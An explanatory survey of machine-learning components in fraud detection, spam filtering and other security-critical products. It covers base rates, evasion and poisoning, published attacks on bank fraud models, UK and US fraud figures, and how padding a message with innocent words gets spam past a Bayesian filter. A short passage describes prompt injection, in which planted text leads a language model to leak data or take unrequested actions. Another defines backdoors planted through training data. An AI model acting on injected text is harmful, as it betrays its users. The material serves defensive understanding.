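# Machine-learning components in safety-critical and security-critical products: where they are used and what happens when they are attacked

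## What a machine-learning component does in a product, and how attackers make it fail

A machine-learning component is a trained model within a larger product that also relies on hand-written rules, ordinary software and people. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit past examples; nobody writes down the rule that the model ends up applying. Banks use these components to detect stolen-card payments, mail providers to catch spam, video sites to choose the next clip, security vendors to recognise malicious software, identity checkers to match faces to passports, and hospitals to read scans. In most of these uses, someone can profit when the model is wrong. An adversarial failure is a wrong output that someone caused deliberately, rather than one that arose by chance.

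### One input's path through a product

When someone pays by card, the bank's software turns the payment into features, the measured facts that the model takes as input, such as the amount, the device, the country and the number of payments from that card in the past hour. From these the model computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, which the bank reads as a degree of suspicion. If the score is above a threshold chosen by someone at the bank, the product blocks the payment, texts the customer or puts the case in an analyst's queue. Fixed rules may overrule the model in either direction. Whether the cardholder disputes the charge in the following weeks, together with the analyst's verdict, determines the payment's label, which records whether it was fraudulent. The bank trains the next version of the model on those labels.

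The other products run on much the same chain. The textbook chapter *From Models to Systems* shows why the whole chain matters, using the example of a toaster whose model sets the toasting time. The model will sometimes burn the toast, but a hard limit on the time and a cheap thermal fuse keep it from starting a fire, without improving the model itself. A companion chapter, *Planning for Mistakes*, advises designers to treat every model as an unreliable component that can be wrong at any moment for unknown reasons. It also separates products by how forcefully they act on the model's output. Some act automatically, some prompt a person to decide, and some only sort or highlight what a person sees. Automatic action is fast but gives nobody a chance to catch a bad output. Prompts give a person that chance, but people start clicking them away when too many arrive.

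A product can also fail in the program logic that combines the outputs of several models. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which drew on full access to deployed systems with millions of users, found that this logic was often the weak point. If one model let an invalid input through, the later models processed data they were not built for, and more accurate models would not have fixed this.

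### Safety-critical, security-critical, and neither

A product is safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill people, and security-critical when its failure lets an attacker in. Software that reads medical scans is safety-critical. Malware detectors, identity checks and spam filters are security-critical. Spam filters are included because one fraudulent message that gets through can expose a company's passwords. A product can be both, like a malware detector on a hospital network, which protects machines that patients depend on.

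Recommendation systems don't fit well under either "safety-critical" or "security-critical". One badly chosen video doesn't injure anyone or give an attacker access to anything. Any harm builds up over many viewers and many small choices, so nobody can identify the moment of failure, and often there is no agreed right recommendation. But a higher ranking is worth money or influence, so these systems still have adversaries. Their recommendations also affect what people do next, and therefore the data the next model learns from.

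### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

A false positive is a harmless case that the product flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. How much each kind matters depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, and intuition is a poor guide to its effect.

Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, that the product detects 99% of harmful cases, and that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Over 100,000 cases the count comes out like this:

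| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are real, about 9%. Roughly nine alerts in ten are false, from a detector that most buyers would call excellent. In general, with base rate $\pi$, detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of alerts that are real is

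$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

and when $\pi$ is tiny the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Overall accuracy hides all of this. The detector above is right in 99.0% of cases, while a product that never flags anything is right in 99.9%.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) put most machine-learning detectors in that field at around one false alarm per hundred harmless events, with rare exceptions reaching one per thousand. In the example above, that tenfold improvement would make about half the alerts real. Developers still underestimate the problem. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms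 than its developers expected, enough to obscure the real alerts. They could have tuned the model to flag fewer commands, at the risk of missing more attacks. Every threshold involves this tradeoff, and choosing one depends on money and staff as much as on statistics.

### How people cause a wrong output

The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

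Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that the model gives the wrong answer. The altered input is an adversarial example if it still serves the attacker's purpose, such as a payment that still moves the money or a malicious program that still does its damage. Two forms of evasion target systems that use cameras. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a false face, such as a photograph, a mask or a screen. In a camera injection attack, the attacker feeds the system prepared or synthetic video in place of the camera's feed.

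In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model. This is possible wherever outsiders supply inputs or labels that are used to train the next version. Some poisoning degrades the model for everyone, while some targets only a few chosen cases. A third kind creates a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker planted in the training data.

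Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, a strong assumption that researchers make mainly to study the worst case. A black-box attack works without access to the model's internals, often by submitting inputs and observing the answers. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. An attacker who cannot make even that many can try a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, developing the attack on it, and then using that attack against the real model. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so this works surprisingly often, and keeping a model secret protects it less than it might seem.

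Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which take in instructions and data as one stream of text. An attacker places text in a web page, message or document, and the model follows it as an instruction. The model may then produce a false summary, leak private data or, if it can operate other software, take an action its user never asked for. According to Vassilev and colleagues, current defences do not fully protect against this, so designers may do better to assume that injection will succeed and limit what a model that reads untrusted text can do.

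Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs that makes its training data less representative, and it can happen without an attacker. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the underlying weakness with a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs and so cannot recognise a fish. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of research, separates this natural change from deliberate attack. That is right for definitions, but the two are hard to tell apart in a running product. Fraudsters who change their methods alter the data for everyone, and a bank that sees strange payments in December may not know at first whether they are Christmas shopping or an attack.

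### When the size of the change matters

Much of the research on evasion starts from one formula. Let $x$ be an input written as a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and let $F(x)$ be the class that the model assigns to it. The attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that moves the input into some other class $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x+\delta)=t$$

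$\lVert \delta \rVert_2$ is the length of the change, computed by squaring every entry of $\delta$, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the attacker will accept any wrong answer, the condition becomes $F(x+\delta)\neq F(x)$. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", posed the problem in this form in 2013 and found that changes too small for a person to see could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In most later work, researchers instead set a maximum length and search for the most damaging change within it.

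For images, the length of a perturbation is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice it, and a photograph that looks unchanged still has the same correct label. But few real attackers need their changes to go unnoticed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes pirates who get a stream of a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright check by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Viewers can see the changes but don't mind, because they also want the stream to get through.

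The formula fits malware even less well. People don't usually look at a program's bytes, so an attacker can change a great many of them without being noticed, but a single wrong byte may stop the program from running. The attacker has to preserve what the program does, and the distance between the original and altered bytes doesn't measure that.

Payments have the same trouble. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether moving an amount from 200 dollars to 201 is "imperceptible", or swapping an Android phone for an iPhone. The question has no sensible answer, and a fraudster who gets 2,000 dollars past the detector instead of 200 has made a large change and is delighted with it. They replace distance with money. If $c(x,x^*)$ is what it costs the attacker to turn the payment $x$ into the version $x^*$,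 and $g(x^*)$ is what a successful $x^*$ brings in, then the attack is worth making when

$$g(x^*) - c(x,x^*) \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the least profit the attacker will accept. Say a different phone and a plausible location cost 150 dollars. A 200-dollar fraud then leaves 50 dollars and a 2,000-dollar fraud leaves 1,850, and only one of them is likely to be worth the evening.

The change of measure also affects defence. In experiments on three datasets, Kireev and colleagues found that training a model to resist attackers while treating every case as equally important could leave it weaker against attackers who target the valuable ones. A bank doesn't know its attackers' costs, but it needs only a lower bound, because a model that resists a cheap attack also resists the same attack when it costs more. It is less clear whether banks can find a useful lower bound, since the prices of stolen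 data and rented devices can fall.

### Why accuracy on test data is little comfort

Developers normally test a model on examples they held back from training. The resulting accuracy is an average that weights each kind of input by how often it appears in those examples. An attacker chooses his inputs and needs only one mistake that he can trigger. Since most trained models give the same output for the same input, he can then use that mistake repeatedly. *Planning for Mistakes* concludes that a model with 99.99% accuracy in testing can be mostly wrong under attack. The inputs that fool the model may be so rare in ordinary traffic that they barely affect the average.

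High accuracy can also come from learning the wrong thing. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained an existing Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese markets. Its accuracy was 99.4%, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When all the apps came from Google's store, accuracy fell only to 98.0%, but the share of malware caught fell to 84.6%. In the first version, the web address of Google's store was one of the strongest signs of a harmless app. The model had partly learned where apps came from, a cue that is unrelated to malice and that an attacker might well imitate.

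Such mistakes are common. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological faults in each. More than half of the papers failed, at least in part, to account properly for attacks on the model itself.

Testing against known attacks helps, but less than it seems to, because a fixed test doesn't represent an attacker who adapts to the defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one group of researchers designed a new attack for each of 13 published defences and got around all of them. Evtimov and colleagues observed that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with thorough knowledge of the software and the model. A product that stops answering after too many suspicious failures can therefore make attacks harder without any improvement to the model.

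### Four questions for any product

To judge how much an adversarial failure matters in a given product, it helps to ask who gains from it, who is harmed by it, how soon anyone notices, and whether anyone can undo it. Accuracy and the labels "safety" and "security" are not enough to judge this by.

Whether to expect an attack depends on what someone would gain from it. An evasion that works in research may never be used in practice if it costs more than it earns. Other people may also pay for attacks, for reasons that are easy to overlook. For example, a seller may want a rival's product made harder to find, or an insurer may want a different diagnosis on a patient's file. Where no one would plausibly benefit from an attack, chance errors and drift probably deserve attention first.

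A model's mistakes often harm people who had no say in setting its decision threshold. When a fraud model wrongly blocks a card payment, the bank loses a fee, and the customer may be stranded at a petrol station. When one party chose the model, another could improve it and a third suffers from its mistakes, the incentive to fix it is weak.

When a false positive blocks a payment, the customer complains within minutes. A false negative can go unnoticed because the product has classified the case as harmless. People discover it only if something outside the model reveals it, such as a disputed charge or a patient getting worse. Until then, the wrong label may be used to retrain the model as if it were correct.

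Designers can make some actions reversible. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of an online marketplace that blocks a seller as a bot but lets the seller appeal to a human or send in an identity document. A refund can likewise make up for a stolen payment, but no remedy exists for a death. Repairing the model is separate from repairing the damage, and it can be slow. Evtimov and colleagues saw products that had to keep old versions of a model running beside the new ones because other software still relied on the old outputs, so a weakness could stay open long after someone found it.

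## Payment fraud detection, from the early 1990s

Card issuers originally relied on hand-written rules to detect fraud, such as refusing a card after too many purchases in a day. In the early 1990s, they began scoring payments with neural networks, which pass inputs through layers of weighted sums and adjust the weights during training. Chase was apparently trying the new method by February 1990, since a patent listing on USPTO.report cites an article from that month about Chase software that learned to detect card fraud.

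The best-documented early system ran at Mellon Bank. Ghosh and Reilly (1994), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network*, trained it on accounts that a card issuer had labelled and tested it on all account activity over the following two months. It caught roughly ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the existing rules, with a twentieth of the false positives. Mellon expected its fraud losses to fall by 40% in 1993, according to American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*. In the same article, Colonial National Bank said it had cut losses from counterfeit cards and cards stolen in the post by as much as half since installing Falcon, a rival product from the San Diego company HNC. FICO, the credit-scoring company, later bought HNC and still sells Falcon.

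Those numbers came from banks and suppliers that had an interest in reporting good results. Outsiders could rarely check such results. The statisticians Bolton and Hand explained in a 2002 review that describing a detection method in public helps criminals evade it, so banks keep their data private and often censor what they publish. Most of the performance figures that payment firms release today are hard to check for the same reason.

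### How a payment gets its score

An online card payment passes from the shop to a payment processor, then to a card network such as Visa, and finally to the bank that issued the card. Each of these firms may run its own model, and the issuing bank makes the final decision. All of this must happen while the customer waits. Stripe, which processes payments for online shops, said in 2023 that its fraud product, Radar, checks more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds.

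A payment record holds little more than an amount, a time, a merchant and a country, so most of the useful evidence comes from comparing the payment with earlier ones. In the 1990s, Fawcett and Provost built a system that used this kind of comparison to detect cloned mobile phones. It had several monitors, each of which learned one aspect of a customer's normal calling and measured how far current calls departed from it. A neural network then weighed the monitors' outputs and raised an alarm when the combined evidence was strong enough. Card fraud models make similar comparisons. They may measure how far the amount is from the cardholder's average, or count how many different cards one device has used in the past hour.

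Good behavioural features can greatly reduce false positives. In *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2018) generated 237 features for each payment from the card's history. On 1.85 million unseen payments from a large multinational bank, their model produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing product. It did about as well when they recomputed the historical features only once a week. This helps explain how a bank can decide so quickly whether to approve a payment, since it can compute many of the features in advance.

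Banks still use rules alongside models because an analyst can write a rule the day a new type of fraud appears, whereas a model first needs labelled examples. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a typical arrangement. The terminal checks the PIN and the balance, and a set of fixed rules refuses some payments. Further rules and a trained model then score the payments that went through, and investigators review the cards ranked most suspicious. Other banks let the model refuse a payment before it goes through, or require a one-time passcode when the score is intermediate.

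Payment firms have recently begun to train much larger models on raw payment records. In May 2025 Stripe announced one trained on tens of billions of payments without fraud labels, much as a language model is trained on text. It turns each payment into a list of numbers that other software can use to assess the payment. Stripe said the model raised the detection rate for card-testing attacks (in which criminals try out stolen card numbers) on its large customers from 59% to 97%. This is impressive if it holds up, but it is the company's own figure and covers only one kind of attack. Card testing creates bursts of related payments, which a model of this kind should detect more easily than a single well-disguised fraud. In 2026 Mastercard described a similar model, which it calls a large tabular model.

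### Labels that arrive late, or never

In *Neural Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp put fraud at one card transaction in a thousand, a rate so low that even a good model raises mostly false alarms. To make fraud a larger share of the training data, developers often discard most of the genuine payments, which complicates setting the threshold, as discussed below.

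Delayed labels make fraud even harder to detect. Investigators can check only a small number of alerts each day, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that only these payments get labels promptly. For the rest, the bank waits to see whether the cardholder complains, which can take weeks. The promptly labeled payments are also unrepresentative, because the model picked them for looking suspicious. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the older, delayed labels, then averaged their scores. On a stream of more than 75 million payments over three years, this found fraud better than one model trained on all the data together. In the combined data, the many old payments outweighed the few recent ones that reflected current fraud.

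When a fraud detector blocks a payment, the bank may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. An honest customer might complain, or might just use another card. If the bank assumes that a blocked payment was fraudulent because nobody complained, the next model learns to repeat the old one's mistakes. The same uncertainty affects figures for prevented fraud, because they depend on judgements about payments that never took place. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the British banking trade body's yearly count, says the industry stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 attempted.

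One remedy is to let a few suspicious payments through at random. Michael Manapat, then at Stripe, described this approach in 2015. Suppose a product would block 10,000 payments in a month, and the bank lets a random 100 of them through. Each of the 100 represents 100 payments, so if 30 turn out to be fraudulent, about 3,000 of the 10,000 were fraudulent and about 7,000 were legitimate. The bank has to pay for the 30 frauds, which may be worthwhile, though a fraud manager would understandably hesitate to approve it.

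Even a settled label can be wrong, because cardholders overlook small thefts on their statements and some dispute purchases they really made. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial models, lists corrupted fraud labels as a form of data poisoning. A thief whose small purchases go unreported poisons the training data even if the thief doesn't know a model exists.

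### Setting the threshold by cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, $L$ the loss if it is, and $C$ the cost of refusing an honest customer. Approving the payment costs $pL$ on average. Blocking it costs $(1-p)C$, because the refusal does damage only when the customer is honest. The bank should block when

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L+C}$$

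Since $p$ is usually small, a good rule of thumb is to block when $pL$ exceeds $C$. Say that refusing an honest customer costs the bank £10 in lost fees, staff time and the risk that the customer leaves. The exact thresholds are then:

| Loss if the payment is fraudulent | Block when the probability of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|
| £20 | 33% |
| £132 | 7.0% |
| £500 | 2.0% |
| £5,000 | 0.2% |

The second row uses the 2025 average loss per case of UK remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details to shop online, by phone or by post. UK Finance reports that this average fell from £300 over about a decade. At £300 the threshold would be 3.2%, so a fraudster who steals only the 2025 average per card can look about twice as suspicious before reaching the threshold.

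If $L$ counts only the £1 taken in a test payment, the formula gives a blocking threshold of 91%. This is too high, because a successful test shows the criminal that the card works. If each successful test led to another £150 of theft on average, $L$ would be £151 and the threshold would drop to about 6%.

The calculation also needs a true probability, and a model trained on a thinned-out set of genuine payments doesn't supply one. If developers kept a fraction $\beta$ of the genuine payments and all of the fraudulent ones, the model's output $p_s$ will be too high. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, give the correction:

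$$p = \frac{\beta p_s}{\beta p_s - p_s + 1}$$

If the training data keeps only one in every hundred genuine payments, an output of 50% corresponds to a real fraud probability of about 1%. A bank that treated the 50% as the real probability would wrongly refuse the £500 payment in the table.

### What refusals cost honest customers

Wedge and colleagues cite industry estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the previous year. Stripe claimed in 2023 that Radar wrongly blocks only 0.1% of legitimate payments. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, that rate means about one legitimate payment is blocked for every fraudulent payment attempted.

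For Delamaire (2009), misclassifying genuine customers was an ethical problem as well as a cost. These errors probably fall unevenly, since a model that flags departures from habit will more often flag people who travel, work irregular hours or send money abroad in an emergency. A frozen account can do more damage than a refused payment, because the customer may need the money in it for rent.

The bank's calculation includes little of this. In the example above, $C$ was £10, the cost of a refusal to the bank. If a refusal cost the bank and the customer £50 in total, the right threshold for a £500 payment would be about 9% instead of 2%. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore block many payments that it would be better overall to approve.

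### How criminals adapt

Criminals can learn a good deal about a fraud detection product by testing stolen card numbers against it. They try small payments to find out which cards still work, then raise the amount until a bank refuses, which gives them a rough idea of its limits. If they know where the victim lives and shops, they can keep to similar merchants and amounts.

Some schemes make the purchase look ordinary. UK Finance describes criminals who advertise discounted goods on fake social media profiles. When someone orders, the criminal buys the item from a legitimate shop with a stolen card and keeps the customer's money. The shop sends the item to a real person at a real address, so the delivery may arouse little suspicion.

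Criminals also get around one-time passcodes by persuading customers to read them out. They then use the code to approve a purchase or to add the customer's card to a digital wallet on their own phone. UK Finance thinks that passcodes have reduced the average loss, but it counted 3.2 million remote purchase cases in 2025, the most it has ever recorded. These cases fell by 19% in the first half of 2026, after campaigns warning customers not to share their codes, as The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026) reports. Over the same period, the number of fraud cases involving online, telephone and mobile banking rose by 38%. This is consistent with the same criminals switching to banking fraud, but it is not known whether they did.

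### Experimental attacks on fraud models

In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) tested what a more technical criminal could do against Banksealer, a tool that ranks online bank transfers for analysts by how far they depart from customers' habits. Using data from a large Italian bank, they built software that made fraudulent transfers resemble the victim's own, and showed that this could work against a detector whose structure the attacker knew.

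*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) addresses the attacker's limited control over what a detector measures. An attacker can choose the amount and time of a payment, but the detector judges totals and averages over the customer's past, which he can influence only indirectly. The paper's transfer attack therefore tests candidate payments on a substitute model before the attacker makes any of them. In tests with two real bank datasets, between 60% and 100% of the frauds evaded detection, depending on the detector. Knowing more about the target made surprisingly little difference, unless the attacker knew everything about it.

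Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted attack algorithms written for images. Those algorithms are usually designed for models that switch their answer at a probability of one half, but a fraud product may act at a far lower score. The researchers adjusted the algorithms to the real threshold, altered only details that a fraudster can change, and discouraged changes that a human analyst would probably spot. Their attack succeeded every time in their experiments, and they reported that it also posed a serious threat to a real production system.

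In both of these approaches, the attacker starts with something valuable, such as a substitute dataset or many free queries. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) designed an attack to need less. Their attacker uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. Each action is a payment, and the reward comes when the detector approves it. The attacker doesn't need to know the cardholder's history or see the detector's scores. The method worked against two kinds of detector on three datasets.

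It is unclear how much of this would work against a real bank. One obstacle is the need for repeated attempts. A declined payment may lead the bank to cancel the card, and card-testing detectors look for runs of odd payments. But stolen cards are plentiful. UK Finance's intelligence unit alone passed 2.8 million compromised card numbers back to issuers in 2025. An attacker who can lose thousands of cards can use some of them to learn how the detector responds.

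In the Carminati experiments, the attacker has more access to the victim, the kind a criminal gets by infecting a customer's computer. BioCatch, which sells behavioural fraud detection, writes in the UK Finance report that malware and remote-access fraud have declined as criminals turn to manipulating people. Such attackers are therefore less typical than they were in 2018, though they still exist.

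The experiments also tend to test a detector that doesn't change, whereas a bank retrains its model, adds rules and has analysts who may notice something that no model flagged. Zeng and colleagues add that private data makes results in this field hard to reproduce, and that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks. Success rates also overstate how well attacks work, because they count payments rather than money. If a thief has to shrink every transfer to match a frugal customer's habits, the attack counts as a success even though the detector has prevented most of the loss. The attacker's profit, which Kireev and colleagues measure, would be more informative. The experiments show convincingly that attackers can evade fraud models and that keeping some details secret is a weak defence, but they provide much less evidence about what an attack would earn.

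### When the real customer makes the payment

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal deceives someone into sending money from their own account. The customer uses their usual phone, from home, and enters the right passcode, so most of the features that expose a thief look normal. Some scams begin with a fake bank security alert and end with the customer moving their savings to "protect" them. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, notes that the victim's available funds are often the only limit on the loss.

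UK Finance distinguishes two kinds of scam. In the first, the customer means to pay a genuine recipient, such as a solicitor, but a criminal supplies different account details. Banks can often catch this by checking the name on the receiving account, and losses from most scams of this kind have fallen to their lowest since 2020. In the second, the customer pays the person they meant to pay, but that person is selling a fake investment or faking a romantic relationship. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

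A name check does not help against a fake investment, and victims who trust the seller tend to ignore warnings. The scam may start with small, ordinary-looking payments. By the time the large ones come, the recipient is a familiar payee, and a model that relies on the customer's history may therefore score them as less risky. The fraud label can also arrive years late, since some victims take that long to realise what happened.

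Banks therefore look for other evidence. They can check whether the receiving account behaves like one that launders money, or whether the customer hesitates unusually while making the payment. UK mobile networks now also give banks real-time signals that may point to a scam in progress. Some receiving accounts are opened with synthetic faces for people who don't exist.

UK losses have shifted steadily towards these scams:

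| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | £744.2m | £703.4m | £343.5m |
| APP fraud | £484.0m | £576.4m | £316.0m |
| Total | £1,228.2m | £1,279.8m | £659.5m |

In the 2026 figures, which LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) also reports, authorised push payment (APP) fraud accounts for 48% of the total, up from 35% in 2020. The average APP case cost about £2,300 in 2025, compared with £158 for card fraud.

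The US government has no single equivalent count. The FTC told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025, about half of it to investment scams. Bank payments accounted for the largest losses. Most victims do not report the fraud, and the FTC estimates that actual losses in 2024 may have been as high as $195.9 billion, compared with about $12 billion reported.

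The FBI's separate count, based on complaints, put cybercrime losses at $20.9 billion for 2025, of which $17.7 billion was fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The FBI attributes $8.6 billion to investment fraud and only $282 million to card and cheque fraud, but its count understates card fraud because people whose cards are stolen usually call their bank instead. In the UK, where banks report the losses, card fraud and APP fraud were roughly equal in 2025.

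### Who pays after a scam

US federal law generally requires banks to refund electronic transfers that someone else made without permission, but not those that the customer was tricked into making. The UK has required payment firms to refund customers who are tricked in this way since 7 October 2024, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025). The rule covers consumers, small businesses and small charities that send money within the UK over Faster Payments, the country's instant transfer system. The sending and receiving firms split the refund equally, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct an excess of up to £100.

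In the reimbursement scheme's first 18 months, victims recovered £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, and the regulator saw no sign that people had become markedly less cautious. But nearly a third of the 438,300 claims fell outside the rule. The 88% also excludes transfers between two accounts at the same firm, which the scheme doesn't cover. The scheme doesn't cover international payments either, and Which? (2026), a consumer group, points to sharp rises in both. UK Finance, which counts authorised push payment (APP) fraud more broadly, found that victims got back 65% of their losses in the first half of 2026.

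The rule lowers the threshold at which a bank should act. A bank that refunded nothing had no direct financial reason to stop a £5,000 transfer that might be a scam. Now the sending bank stands to lose about £2,500, and if stopping an honest customer still costs it £10, it should act whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 0.4%. About 249 of every 250 payments at that threshold are honest, so refusing them outright would be intolerable. A warning, a phone call or a short delay is a better first step. The receiving bank now bears the other half of the loss, and it is often better placed to notice that an account is collecting money from strangers.

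### What bank supervisors require

For fifteen years, the main US guidance on checking bank models was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter of April 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April as SR 26-2, replaced both that letter and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. Two other bank regulators, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), adopted the new guidance at the same time.

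The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A fraud score fits this definition. The OCC asks banks to examine whether a model's design is sound, compare its outputs with later outcomes, monitor it in use and validate products they buy from suppliers. For a fraud model, this would mean testing it on data from a later period than its training data, and tracking missed fraud and false alarms as disputes come in.

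The OCC states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes fixed rules that have no statistical theory behind them, although a fraud product's decisions often depend on how such rules combine with the score. Evtimov and colleagues identified this combination as the weak point.

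The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a consultancy's reading, other AI models remain covered. The new transaction models are hard to classify under this distinction, because they learn in much the same way as a language model but may produce only a fraud score. The US agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

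In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles have applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to calculate their capital needs with their own models. On both sides of the Atlantic, validators who compare a model's scores with what later happened lack some of the labels they need. They can count the frauds that customers reported, but they may have no outcomes for the payments that the product marked for blocking, unless the bank let a few of them through.

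## Spam and phishing filters, from the late 1990s

The first spam filters used rules that users wrote, such as sending every message that contained "free money" to a junk folder. Spammers changed their wording, so users had to keep rewriting the rules. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) replaced the rules with a model that learned from a user's own sorted mail how strongly each word indicated spam. Spammers then learned to mislead the model, and researchers began to study how. Tekeste and colleagues trace the study of attacks on trained models largely to these filters, and call it a misconception that the field began with image recognition around 2014.

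### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

The filter counts how often each word occurs in past spam and in past legitimate mail. For a new message containing the words $w_1,\dots,w_n$, it combines the counts with Bayes' theorem:

$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}{P(\text{legit}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}=\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

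The left side is the odds that the message is spam. The first fraction on the right is the odds before anyone reads the message, and each later fraction gives how many times more likely a word is to appear in spam than in legitimate mail.

In this example, the message is "claim free prize" and half of all mail is spam, so the odds that the message is spam start at 1. The word frequencies are invented, and the example ignores words absent from the message, which the full method also counts.

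| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| free | 20% | 2% | 10 |
| prize | 10% | 0.2% | 50 |

The odds are 6 × 10 × 50 = 3,000 to 1, a probability of 99.97%.

Multiplying the ratios like this treats words as independent of each other within spam and within legitimate mail, but words like "free" and "prize" often appear together. The filter therefore counts much the same evidence twice, and its probabilities end up too close to 0 or 1. Sahami and colleagues knew their probabilities were inaccurate, but found that the method still sorted mail well.

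The filter classified a message as spam only if its estimated probability of being spam exceeded 99.9%, because losing a legitimate message harms the user much more than seeing an unwanted one. Under the cost rule for card payments, that threshold is right if losing a legitimate message is 999 times as bad as letting a spam message through.

On 251 archived messages, the filter caught 94.3% of the spam using words alone, and 98.3%, with no false positives, when it also used about 35 typical phrases and 20 other facts, such as whether the message had arrived at night. In a week-long test on one person's incoming mail, it caught 36 of 45 spam messages and flagged 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was a spam that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...", and the other two were news stories. The live test was harder partly because it included legitimate mail that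 people read once and delete, and many such messages were already missing from the archived folders.

### Adding innocent words

A spammer can't easily sell a prize without mentioning it, but can add words that are commoner in legitimate mail. Suppose "Thursday" is four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, and "meeting" and "agenda" are each ten times as common. The filter multiplies the odds by a quarter, then by a tenth, then by another tenth:

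| Message | Odds of spam | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| claim free prize | 3,000 to 1 | 99.97% |
| claim free prize Thursday | 750 to 1 | 99.87% |
| claim free prize Thursday meeting | 75 to 1 | 98.7% |
| claim free prize Thursday meeting agenda | 7.5 to 1 | 88.2% |

At a threshold of 99.9%, the word "Thursday" alone is enough to get the message through. The strict threshold protects legitimate mail but also makes the filter easier for spammers to evade.

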